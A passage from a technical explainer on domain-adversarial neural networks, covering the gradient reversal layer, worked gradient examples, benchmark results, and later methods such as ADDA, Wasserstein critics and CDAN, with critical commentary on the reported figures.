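Such a point is a saddle point, because $E$ is lowest there in some directions and highest in others. The domain loss enters $E$ with a minus sign, so the discriminator minimises its own loss by maximising $E$. The feature extractor minimises $E$ by lowering the label loss and raising the domain loss. If the two feature distributions match exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every example, and each of the two averages of the domain loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

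Each training step moves the three sets of weights as follows, with $\mu$ as the step size:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}$$

These updates are the same as those for an ordinary network with two outputs, one for the label and one for the domain, except for the minus sign in front of $\lambda$. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would help the discriminator, and the features of the two domains would move apart.

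Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the discriminator's loss is a good measure of how far apart the two domains' features are only if the discriminator is optimal. The features change at every step, so the discriminator is always somewhat out of date. Training it to convergence after each change would be very slow, so the method updates all three parts together.

### The gradient reversal layer

Deep-learning software applies gradient descent to every weight on the same loss, and it has no built-in way to let one part of a network climb while the rest descends. Ganin and Lempitsky got around this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. On the forward pass the layer outputs its input unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. It has no weights of its own. They write it as a "pseudo-function" $R_\lambda$ with two properties:

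$$R_\lambda(f) = f, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{df} = -\lambda I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. No real function has both, since the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is $I$. Software can still implement the layer, because the forward and backward passes are separate pieces of code.

The layer works because of the order in which backpropagation applies the chain rule. Starting from the domain loss, it first computes the derivatives for the discriminator's own weights, and these never pass through the layer. It then reaches the features and computes $\partial L_d/\partial f$. Every derivative further back is a product that contains this factor:

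$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f} = \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_f}$$

Multiplying $\partial L_d/\partial f$ by $-\lambda$ therefore multiplies all the feature extractor's derivatives of the domain loss by $-\lambda$ and leaves the discriminator's as they were. Gradient descent on the plain sum $L_y + L_d$ then produces exactly the three updates above. In pseudocode, with the settings of the image experiments, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed:

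```
repeat until training ends:
    lambda <- 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1
    draw 64 source images x_s with labels y_s, and 64 target images x_t

    f_s <- G_f(x_s)
    f_t <- G_f(x_t)

    L_y <- average label loss of G_y(f_s) against y_s
    L_d <- average domain loss of G_d(R(f_s)) against 0
         + average domain loss of G_d(R(f_t)) against 1

    backpropagate L_y + L_d        # R multiplies the gradient by -lambda
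    for every weight w in G_f, G_y and G_d:
        w <- w - mu * (gradient on w)
```

After training, the user discards the discriminator and the reversal layer. The remaining network is an ordinary classifier that needs no more computation to run than a source-only model.

The 2016 paper by Ganin and colleagues has a sign error in the objective for the network with a reversal layer, where it puts a minus sign in front of the domain loss. In an implementation that follows the printed formula, the minus sign cancels the reversal layer's effect on the feature extractor, which would then learn to make the domains easier to separate, while the discriminator would learn to give wrong answers. The 2014 version has the correct plus sign.

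Both papers also state that these updates converge to a saddle point, but neither proves it. Gradient descent on a single fixed loss lowers that loss if the steps are small enough. Here each side's step changes the other side's loss, so no single quantity has to fall.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the feature extractor has a single weight, $f = wx$, and the discriminator outputs the probability $\sigma(uf)$ that an example comes from the target domain, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a target example with $x = 1$, let $w = 0.5$ and $u = 2$. The feature is 0.5, the discriminator outputs $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and its loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$.

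For a target example, the derivative of the loss with respect to $uf$ is $\sigma(uf) - 1 = -0.269$. Multiplying by $u$ gives $\partial L_d/\partial f = -0.538$, and multiplying by $x$ gives the same value for the gradient on $w$. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would raise $w$ to 0.554 and the discriminator's confidence to 0.752. With the reversal layer and $\lambda = 1$, the gradient that reaches $w$ is +0.538, so $w$ falls to 0.446 and the confidence to $\sigma(0.892) = 0.709$.

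The same step also updates the discriminator. The gradient on $u$ is $-0.269 \times 0.5 = -0.134$, which the reversal layer doesn't change, so $u$ rises from 2 to 2.013. With both changes the confidence is 0.711, so the discriminator's update restores a little of the lost confidence.

A second example, from the source domain, has $x = -1$ and a feature of −0.5. The discriminator gives "target" a probability of 0.269, so it is as confident of the right answer as before. The gradient on $w$ is again −0.538, and the reversed step again lowers $w$. Both examples push $w$ towards 0, where their features coincide and the discriminator cannot distinguish them. If the label also depends on the sign of $x$, the label loss pushes $w$ away from 0, and $\lambda$ affects where the two losses balance.

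### Raising λ during training

At the start of training the discriminator's weights are random, so its gradient carries no useful information about how the domains differ. Ganin and Lempitsky called this a noisy signal. To suppress it, they raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 as the fraction $p$ of training completed went from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1$$

This gives a weight of 0.05 after 1% of training, 0.46 after 10% and 0.99 after 50%, so the weight is nearly constant for the second half of training. At $\lambda = 0.46$, the step in the example above would lower $w$ only to 0.475. The constant 10 was their first choice, and they did not tune it.

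The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The updates printed in the 2016 paper also multiply the discriminator's step by $\lambda$, which would stop it from learning at the start. But in their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues kept the discriminator's weight at 1, so the discriminator trained as fast as the label predictor. It therefore learns something about the domains before its gradient has much effect on the features.

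The step size falls from 0.01 to about 0.0017 over training, following $\mu_p = 0.01/(1+10p)^{0.75}$. This schedule was chosen to give a low error on the source domain, which can be measured without target labels.

Reversal also has a weakness when the domains are easy to separate. If the discriminator gives a target example a probability of 0.99, the derivative with respect to $uf$ is only −0.01, and reversing its sign leaves it just as small, so the feature extractor gets almost no gradient when the domains are furthest apart. In an appendix, Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative taken from generative adversarial networks, which train a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones. The feature extractor minimises the discriminator's loss with the domain labels swapped. For the same target example, the derivative is then 0.99, which has the same sign as the reversed one. They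 tried this and saw no significant improvement, so they kept the reversal layer.

### Two interlocking crescents

The simplest experiment in the 2016 paper uses points in the plane. The source consists of two interlocking crescents, one for each class, with 150 points in each. The target is a new sample of the same two crescents, rotated by 35 degrees and without labels. The network has 15 hidden units, and $\lambda$ is 6.

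For comparison, Ganin and colleagues trained the same network but kept the discriminator's gradient from reaching the hidden layer, while the discriminator itself still learned. This network classified the source sample correctly but misclassified part of the target sample. The adversarial network classified both samples without error.

The difference comes from the hidden units, each of which divides the plane along a straight line. In the ordinary network, these lines fell into three groups, which together formed a zigzag boundary between the crescents. Most of the lines also roughly captured the rotation, so a discriminator could use them to tell the samples apart. Under adversarial training, the two most common kinds of line disappeared. Crescent tips of opposite classes lay close together in the ordinary network's features but at opposite corners in the adversarial network's features.

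After the 35-degree rotation, most target points still lie near source points of their own class. Rotating the crescents by 180 degrees about their common centre would instead put each one exactly where the other had been. The inputs would then have the same distribution in both domains, so a discriminator could only guess, yet a perfect source classifier would get every target point wrong.

### Digits and road signs

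For images, Ganin and colleagues took convolutional networks from earlier work and added a discriminator. The discriminator had two hidden layers of 1,024 units in all but the MNIST experiments. They note that a discriminator should be at least as flexible as the label predictor for the theory to apply, but they call their own designs arbitrary and expect tuning to improve the results.

| Source → target | Source-only | Subspace alignment | DANN | Trained on target | Gap closed by DANN |
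|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 56.9% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.7% | 86.4% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 59.3% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic → real road signs | 79.0% | 81.7% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies. For MNIST-M, Ganin and colleagues report 52.9% instead of 56%, which doesn't match their own accuracies. They gave subspace alignment an advantage by choosing its main setting to maximise accuracy on the target test data, but it closed at most an eighth of any gap and made the classifier slightly worse on SVHN.

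These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels, but many errors remain. After adaptation from SVHN, the network still misclassified 26% of MNIST digits, compared with 0.6% for a network trained on MNIST. The table gives one accuracy for each case and does not show how much it varies between training runs.

In the September 2014 version, Ganin and Lempitsky tested two milder changes to MNIST that help to explain why MNIST-M is hard. Thickening the strokes barely hurt the source-only model, which got 96.8% right, and adaptation raised this to 98.3%. Putting plain white digits over photographs cluttered the background but left the strokes' colour unchanged. The source-only model scored 91.7% on these images, and adaptation raised this to 94.8%. On MNIST-M, where difference blending also changes the strokes, the source-only model scored only 57.5%, and adaptation raised this to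 81.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from strokes whose colour varies with the photograph, and only a small part comes from the background.

The synthetic digits experiment tests a common practical case, where the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky rendered about 500,000 images from Windows fonts, varying the position, rotation, colours and blur. They tuned the amount of variation by hand to resemble SVHN, and the main remaining difference was the structured clutter around real house numbers. They had therefore already used some knowledge of the target to build the source, which may be why the source-only model reaches 86.7% accuracy, close to the ceiling of 92.2%.

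The road-sign task had 43 classes instead of 10. The source data were 100,000 synthetic images, and the unlabelled target data were 31,367 photographs from a German benchmark. Ganin and colleagues also tried adding 430 labelled photographs, ten for each class. Training on all three sets together gave the lowest validation error, which suggests that adversarial training can still help when a few target labels exist. They left a thorough test of this for later.

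### Failure from MNIST to SVHN

The same method raised accuracy by 19 points from SVHN to MNIST, but from MNIST to SVHN accuracy did not rise above the source-only model's level of about 25%. In 2014 Ganin and Lempitsky left this case as a challenge for future work. In the joint paper, Ganin and colleagues reported it as a failure and said they knew of no unsupervised method that could do it.

They suggest that the starting features explain the difference. Features learned from SVHN already largely mix the two domains, while features learned from MNIST clearly separate them. MNIST contains only white strokes on black, so training on it does not teach a network to ignore backgrounds, neighbouring digits or changes of colour.

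The objective also does not ensure that SVHN digits are matched to the correct MNIST class. The label loss constrains only the features of MNIST images. The features of SVHN images are trained only to look like MNIST features to the discriminator, and a 3 that lands among the MNIST 8s does this as well as one that lands among the 3s. When the source-only model already classifies most target digits correctly, small changes to the features tend to move each digit towards its own class, but at 25% accuracy most digits start nearer to a wrong one.

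### Office objects and pedestrians

The Office benchmark contains photographs of 31 kinds of office object in three domains: product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a digital SLR camera, and webcam images. The largest domain has only 2,817 images, too few to train a deep network from scratch. Ganin and colleagues therefore started from AlexNet, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and continued its training with the discriminator attached.

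| Source → target | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam | 64.2% | 73.0% |
| SLR → webcam | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Webcam → SLR | 97.8% | 99.2% |

Only the transfer from Amazon to webcam left much room for improvement. Training used all the available target images, without their labels, including the images used to measure accuracy. This protocol is common, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on webcam images left out of training.

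On the same task, two methods that match the means of the features had reached 61.8% and 68.5%. The one at 61.8% used the same network architecture as DANN, but it also scored below the 64.2% that Ganin and colleagues got from their source-only model, which had no adaptation. Some of DANN's 11-point advantage must therefore come from other differences in training, not from using a discriminator instead of a difference of means. DANN's gain of 8.8 points over the source-only model is the safer estimate of what the discriminator contributed.

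They also noticed that target accuracy fell slightly late in training while source accuracy kept rising. The decline was much stronger when they switched the discriminator off, so they concluded that the adversarial loss works partly as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

In their last image experiment, Ganin and colleagues replaced the label predictor so that the network could do person re-identification, which means finding photographs of the same pedestrian from different cameras. The people in the target collection do not appear in the source, so there are no shared classes to predict. The network instead turns each photograph into 500 numbers, and training makes these similar for two photographs of the same person. They treated each of three collections of photographs as a domain. Given enough training steps, adversarial training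 improved matching for all eight pairs they tried, most clearly for pairs that included the collection least like the others. The reversal layer needed no change, because it acts only on features and domain labels.

### Twelve tasks with product reviews

The experiments on Amazon reviews are closest to the earlier theory and give the weakest support for the method. The four domains (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) form twelve tasks, one for each ordered pair. Reviews with four or five stars are labelled positive and the rest negative. Each learner got 2,000 labelled source reviews, represented by 5,000 word and word-pair features, and DANN also got 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The networks had one hidden layer, and their settings came from reverse validation, which uses no target labels.

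Averaging the twelve accuracies that Ganin and colleagues report gives the following:

| Features | DANN | Same network without adaptation | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words and word pairs | 76.3% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 81.3% | 80.3% | 80.2% |

On the original features, adversarial training raised average accuracy across the twelve tasks by 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from one task, DVDs to electronics, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.4%. The average gain over the other eleven tasks was about 0.02 points. From books to electronics, DANN was 1.4 points less accurate than the same network without adaptation.

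Ganin and colleagues nonetheless report that DANN is significantly better, with a probability of 0.87 against the ordinary network and 0.83 against the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. These figures come from the Poisson binomial test, which Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand (2012) proposed in *Bayesian Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms on Single and Multiple Datasets* for comparing two methods over several tasks. The test estimates, for each task, the probability that one method is really better, then combines these estimates into the probability that it is better on most tasks.

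This helps explain how an average gain of 0.2 points can look impressive. DANN was ahead of the ordinary network on nine tasks, level on one and behind on two. The size of a margin affects the test only by changing the probability that one method is better on that task. A very small lead therefore adds little, but several modest leads can add up, and a heavy loss on one task counts as no more than one task lost. Even taken at face value, a probability of 0.87 leaves a 13% chance that DANN is not the better method, more than the 5% researchers usually accept before calling a result significant.

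Sampling error is another reason for caution. The test sets contained 3,000 to 6,000 reviews, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points. In ten of the twelve tasks, the two networks differed by 0.6 points or less. The data are consistent with either a small benefit on reviews or none. Ganin and colleagues concluded that their approach "successfully helps to find a representation suitable for the target domain", which is more than these figures support.

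### Better transfer from features that separate the domains

The much larger gain in the second row of the table comes mainly from a different method, the denoising autoencoder. It learns to restore an input after some of it has been deleted, and it needs no labels. For reviews, it deletes words at random and predicts them from the words that are left. If "superb" and "excellent" tend to occur with the same words, a review containing only "superb" and a review containing only "excellent" will resemble each other once restored. A classifier that has learned from book reviews that "superb" is praise can then recognise praise in a kitchen review that uses "excellent" instead.

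Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012) introduced a faster denoising autoencoder in *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*. Their model restores deleted words with a linear map and minimises the average squared error over all possible deletions. This average has an exact formula because it depends only on how often words occur together and how likely they are to survive. If each word survives with a probability of 0.5, a pair of words survives with a probability of 0.25. They stacked several such layers, applied a nonlinear function after each one, and trained an ordinary linear classifier on the result. Across 380 transfer tasks between 20 kinds of product, the average error fell from 13.93% to 10.33%. On several tasks in a smaller set, a classifier trained on another product's transformed reviews beat one trained on labelled target reviews in their original form.

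Chen and colleagues then measured the proxy A-distance, which is high when a classifier can easily tell the domains apart. They expected the new features to lower it, but it rose. They mention that Glorot and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2011 with an earlier denoising autoencoder.

Their explanation is that the features are better for any task, including recognising the domain. If an electronics review mentions Blu-ray, the autoencoder may fill in "dvd player". That doesn't indicate whether the customer was satisfied, but it makes it more obvious that the review isn't about a book. The design also contributes to the result, because Chen and colleagues kept the original word features alongside the new ones. Any linear rule that had separated the domains was still available, so the H-divergence for linear classifiers could not have fallen, whatever the autoencoder learned.

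Ganin and colleagues reproduced the increase and remarked that it seems to contradict the theory of Ben-David and colleagues. There is no strict contradiction, because the divergence is only one of the three terms in the bound on the target error, and features that group words of praise together could well reduce another, the best joint error $\lambda^*$. The target error can also fall even when the bound rises. But the result is evidence against using the proxy A-distance alone to choose between sets of features.

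Running DANN on the autoencoder's features sharply reduced the distance and raised the average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.3%. The probability that DANN was better than the same network without adaptation was 0.92. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the lower distance might explain the improvement, but in the rest of their review experiments, distance and accuracy seem only loosely related. On the original features, adversarial training also clearly lowered the distance, but accuracy hardly changed. The autoencoder improved the ordinary network's accuracy by more than four points even though it increased the distance.

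## 2015–2018: other discriminators and the distances they measure

A discriminator's loss depends on how much the source and target features overlap. The relation is exact for an ideal discriminator, which can output any probability for any feature vector. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues derived this relation for networks that generate images in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), and the same algebra applies to features.

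Write $p_s(f)$ and $p_t(f)$ for the probabilities of a feature vector $f$ in the source and the target. Let $D(f)$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to "source", which is $1-G_d(f)$ in the earlier notation. The sum of the two average domain losses is

$$L_D = -\sum_f \left[\,p_s(f)\log D(f) + p_t(f)\log(1-D(f))\,\right]$$

An ideal discriminator can choose $D(f)$ separately for every $f$, so it can minimise each term on its own. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $D$ is $p_s/D - p_t/(1-D)$. Setting this to zero gives

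$$D^*(f) = \frac{p_s(f)}{p_s(f)+p_t(f)}$$

A feature vector that is three times as common in the source as in the target gets a probability of 0.75.

To find the loss of this discriminator, let $m = (p_s+p_t)/2$ be the average of the two distributions, so that $D^* = p_s/2m$. Substituting gives

$$L_D^* = 2\log 2 - \sum_f p_s\log\frac{p_s}{m} - \sum_f p_t\log\frac{p_t}{m}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is half the total of the two sums, so $L_D^* = 2\log 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}$. JS is 0 for identical distributions and $\log 2$ for distributions that do not overlap. A feature extractor that raises the loss of an ideal discriminator therefore lowers JS. JS belongs to a family called f-divergences, which some later methods use more generally.

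In the earlier covariate-shift example, 80% of source digits and 30% of target digits have a bar. Given only this feature, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.8/1.1 = 0.727 for a digit with a bar and 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 for one without. Its total loss is 1.121, compared with 1.386 for guessing. Half the difference, about 0.13, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents this result as an idealised case. As with the proxy A-distance, a real discriminator can understate the divergence if it is worse than the ideal discriminator, or overstate it if it memorises a finite sample. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) finds that training pushes a discriminator towards fitting its sample, whatever the sample's size.

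### Domains that do not overlap

Suppose every source feature equals 0 and every target feature equals some number $\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is 0, a discriminator can achieve zero loss by outputting 1 for source features and 0 for target features. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore $\log 2$ (about 0.693) whether $\theta$ is 10 or 0.001, and it drops to 0 only when $\theta$ is 0. Moving the target features slightly closer to the source features doesn't change the divergence, so the feature extractor gets no gradient.

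The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, depends on how far apart the features are. If we picture the source distribution as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to form the target distribution. Here all of it travels from 0 to $\theta$, so the distance is $|\theta|$. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

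*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same comparison with two parallel lines in the plane. Its definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence omits the factor of ½, which would make the constant $2\log 2$ instead of $\log 2$.

Perfect separation also happens with real networks. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou froze an image generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps.

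*A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes their remedy, which is to add random noise to both distributions so that they overlap. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, the two points become bell curves centred on 0 and $\theta$. For a source feature at 0, the derivative of the ideal discriminator's loss is then

$$\frac{\theta}{1+e^{\theta^2/2}}$$

This is 0.38 for $\theta = 1$ but 0.0013 for $\theta = 4$, so the noise has to be about as wide as the gap. The Wasserstein distance has a gradient of size 1 in both cases.

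### Confusion and flipped labels

A simpler remedy is to keep the discriminator and change the loss that trains the feature extractor. Gradient reversal trains the feature extractor to increase the discriminator's loss in any way it can, including by producing features that the discriminator confidently misclassifies. Such features still reveal the domain, because flipping every prediction would make it correct.

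Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, trained the extractor on a domain confusion loss instead:

$$L_{conf} = -\tfrac12\log D(f) - \tfrac12\log(1-D(f))$$

The feature extractor's loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the discriminator outputs 0.5, and it is 1.204 when the output is 0.1 or 0.9. The discriminator still learns from the correct domain labels. Training alternates between the two networks, updating one while the other's weights stay fixed.

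The losses differ most when the discriminator is confident. Let $z$ be the score that the discriminator converts into a probability, $D = \sigma(z)$. For a source example, the derivative of the extractor's loss with respect to $z$ is:

| Discriminator's output $D$ | Gradient reversal, $1-D$ | Flipped labels, $D$ | Domain confusion, $D-\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
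| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

A positive value means the extractor's step lowers $D$. Domain confusion gives a strong gradient at $D = 0.99$ and none at $D = 0.5$, and it raises $D$ if the discriminator becomes wrong.

Tzeng and colleagues tested whether the features still revealed the domain by training support vector machines to tell Amazon product pictures from webcam images. Accuracy was 99% with the original features and 56% after confusion training. The distance between the domains, calculated with the proxy formula, fell from 1.96 to 0.24.

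The gain in recognising objects was much smaller. With three labelled target images per class, adding domain confusion raised average accuracy on the Office benchmark from 81.5% to 82.1%. In another test, 15 of the 31 classes had labelled target images, and accuracy on the other 16 was 64.8% with domain confusion and 62.0% for the source-only model. Tzeng and colleagues warn that confusing the domains doesn't guarantee that the classes line up.

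### ADDA: a separate extractor for the target

Flipped labels are standard in generative adversarial networks, where the distribution of real images stays fixed and only the generated images change. In domain-adversarial training, both feature distributions usually change, so the discriminator can respond to flipped labels by reversing its predictions, and training may oscillate.

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, avoided this by fixing the source features. Their method, ADDA, also gives each domain its own feature extractor, because they thought a single network that had to handle both kinds of image might be hard to optimise. Training runs as follows:

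1. Train a source extractor $M_s$ and a label predictor on the labelled source images, then freeze both.
2. Copy the weights of $M_s$ into a target extractor $M_t$. Train a discriminator to tell $M_s(x_s)$ from $M_t(x_t)$, and train $M_t$ to minimise $-\mathbb{E}_T[\log D(M_t(x))]$, the discriminator's loss with the target examples labelled "source".
3. Classify target images with $M_t$ followed by the frozen label predictor.

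The printed objective lists $M_s$ among the weights that the adversarial loss updates, but according to the text it stays fixed. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) also freezes it.

The drawback of separate extractors is that the label loss never reaches $M_t$ in ADDA, whereas in DANN it keeps acting on the shared extractor. Only the weights copied from the source extractor connect a target image of a 3 with the source images of 3s, and Tzeng and colleagues note that without careful initialisation the target extractor may quickly reach a useless solution.

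They compared the losses on digits with the same small convolutional network, LeNet. USPS is a collection of digits from American mail.

| Method | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | SVHN → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | – |
| Domain confusion | 79.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

The table omits one score, which Tzeng and colleagues copied from the 2016 DANN paper, where the network was different. ADDA clearly leads on the two easier shifts, but it changes both the loss and the sharing of weights, so the table can't show which change is responsible.

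In a harder test, ADDA adapted a network trained on colour photographs of indoor objects to depth images, in which each pixel records distance. Overall accuracy on 19 classes rose from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. Before adaptation, the network classified most of the depth images as pillows. Adaptation raised accuracy on counters from 2.9% to 44.7%, but accuracy stayed at zero on the three classes that the network had never classified correctly. This would be expected if adaptation can only improve classes that the network already gets partly right.

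### Replacing the discriminator with a critic

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, trained the extractor on the Wasserstein distance itself. Computing it from the definition would mean searching over every way to move the earth. An equivalent formula searches over functions instead:

$$W(p_s,p_t) = \max_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_S[c(f)] - \mathbb{E}_T[c(f)]$$

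The maximum is over 1-Lipschitz functions $c$, which means that the values of $c$ at any two feature vectors differ by no more than the distance between the vectors. In the example with two points and a positive $\theta$, the function $c(f) = -f$ gives $0-(-\theta) = \theta$, the correct distance. Without the Lipschitz condition, multiplying $c$ by a large enough number would make the difference arbitrarily large.

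A neural network called the critic plays the part of $c$. It outputs a score of any size instead of a probability, so there is no sigmoid to flatten its gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues limited its slope by clipping every weight to a small range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Shen and colleagues used a gradient penalty from later work on image generation. The critic maximises

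$$\mathbb{E}_S[c(f)] - \mathbb{E}_T[c(f)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert\nabla c(\hat f)\rVert - 1)^2\right]$$

where $\hat f$ includes source features, target features and random points on the lines between them, and $\gamma$ is 10. For each batch of images the critic takes five steps. The extractor and label predictor then take one step to reduce the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimated distance, without the penalty. Extra critic training makes this method slower than DANN, but a better critic gives a better gradient, whereas a better discriminator can give almost none.

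Shen and colleagues also proved a bound by the same steps as the 2010 theorem. If all predictors in the class are $K$-Lipschitz and errors are average absolute differences, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + 2K\,W(p_s,p_t) + \lambda^*$$

With $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.05, the middle term is 10 percentage points. The bound still includes the best joint error $\lambda^*$, which no critic can measure.

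The distance also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by 10 divides $W$ by 10, though the domains are as easy to tell apart as before. A label predictor that makes the same predictions from the smaller features has a $K$ ten times as large, so the bound does not improve. A falling critic loss is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the scale of the features stays about the same.

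Within each dataset, every method used the same network. The first column gives the average over twelve tasks with Amazon reviews, and the second gives the average over twelve tasks with images of ten kinds of object from four small collections.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Office-Caltech objects |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| DANN | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| Matching means (MMD) | 81.2% | 92.0% |
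| Matching covariances (CORAL) | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| Wasserstein critic | 82.4% | 92.7% |

The critic beat DANN by 1.7 points on reviews and 5.1 on objects. But on reviews it was only 0.3 points ahead of CORAL, which compares how pairs of features vary together and needs no adversary. Shen and colleagues report each method's best result from a search over settings, so the scores are probably better than a user without target labels could expect.

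They attribute the advantage over DANN to more reliable gradients. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on artificial data, in which the domain classifier's loss fell almost to zero and DANN failed, while the critic succeeded. They designed the data to produce this failure and call the experiment "rather restrictive". On the real datasets, the critic's extra training steps could also explain part of the difference.

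### Matching the features but swapping the classes

These distances compare the features of all source images with those of all target images, regardless of class. Suppose each image's feature is a single number, and images of 3s and 8s are equally common. The source 3s lie at −1 and the source 8s at +1. Before adaptation, the target 3s lie at 0.8 and the target 8s at −0.6.

Moving the target 3s onto the source 8s takes a shift of 0.2, and moving the target 8s onto the source 3s takes 0.4, an average of 0.3. The correct matching would take shifts of 1.8 and 1.6, an average of 1.7. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 0.3, and the shortest way to reduce it swaps the classes. After the swap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance are both 0, and the label predictor still gets every source digit right but every target digit wrong.

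Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, tried to make swaps less likely by giving the discriminator the predicted classes as well. In their method, CDAN, the discriminator's input is the product $f\otimes g$, which multiplies every feature by every class probability $g$ from the label predictor. The extractor and label predictor minimise

$$L_y + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_S[\log D(f\otimes g)] + \mathbb{E}_T[\log(1-D(f\otimes g))]\right)$$

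With one feature and two classes, $f\otimes g$ is a pair of numbers. A digit with feature −1 that the network confidently classifies as a 3 becomes (−1, 0), and one with feature +1 that it classifies as an 8 becomes (0, 1).

Multiplying the feature by each predicted class probability can reveal differences that a simple discriminator would miss. Suppose the source 3s lie at −1 and the source 8s at +1, while the target 3s lie at −3 and the target 8s at +3, and the classifier labels them all correctly and confidently. The average feature is 0 in both domains, so a discriminator of the form $\sigma(af+b)$ can do no better than output 0.5 for every digit. The products are (−1, 0) and (0, 1) for the source and (−3, 0) and (0, 3) for the target. Subtracting the first number from the second gives 1 for every source digit and 3 for every target digit, which separates the domains perfectly.

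Concatenating the feature and the class probabilities, instead of multiplying them, would not help this discriminator, because all the averages would still be equal. Long and colleagues tried concatenation on two Office tasks, and it did not work.

The number of products grows with the number of classes, and 256 features with 31 classes give 7,936. When there are more than 4,096, Long and colleagues replace the full product with a shorter vector. They multiply $f$ and $g$ by fixed random matrices and then multiply the results entry by entry. On Office this lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points, depending on how they drew the random numbers.

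### How wrong predictions limit CDAN

The conditional discriminator needs the class of each target image, but it has only the label predictor's guess. In the swap example, the label predictor classifies a target 3 at 0.8 as an 8, so its product is (0, 0.8). The nearest source digits are the 8s at (0, 1), so adversarial training against the conditional discriminator pulls the 3 towards them and reinforces the mistake.

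Once the swap is complete, even an ideal discriminator could not detect it, because the label predictor computes $g$ from $f$ in the same way for both domains. If $f$ has the same distribution in both, $f\otimes g$ does too. CDAN can therefore help only by guiding the features towards a better match during training, which requires enough of the early predictions to be right.

Long and colleagues reduce the influence of uncertain predictions by weighting each example by $1+e^{-H(g)}$, where $H(g) = -\sum_c g_c\log g_c$ is the entropy of the class probabilities. A completely confident prediction has an entropy of 0 and a weight of 2, even if it is wrong. A prediction that gives 31 classes equal probability still has a weight of 1.03, about half the maximum.

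"Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation" describes the average of $f\otimes g$ as a list of the average features in each class, but each entry is also multiplied by the class's frequency. If 3s make up half of the source and a tenth of the target, the averages of $f\otimes g$ differ even when the 3s look identical, so CDAN does not protect against label shift.

Long and colleagues compared the methods on Office and on Office-Home, which has 65 classes and four domains, including clip art and photographs. The scores are averages over six tasks for Office and twelve for Office-Home. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

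| Method | Office, AlexNet | Office, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 70.1% | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| DANN | 74.3% | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| ADDA | 74.7% | 82.9% | – |
| CDAN | 77.0% | 86.6% | 63.8% |
| CDAN with entropy weights | 77.7% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

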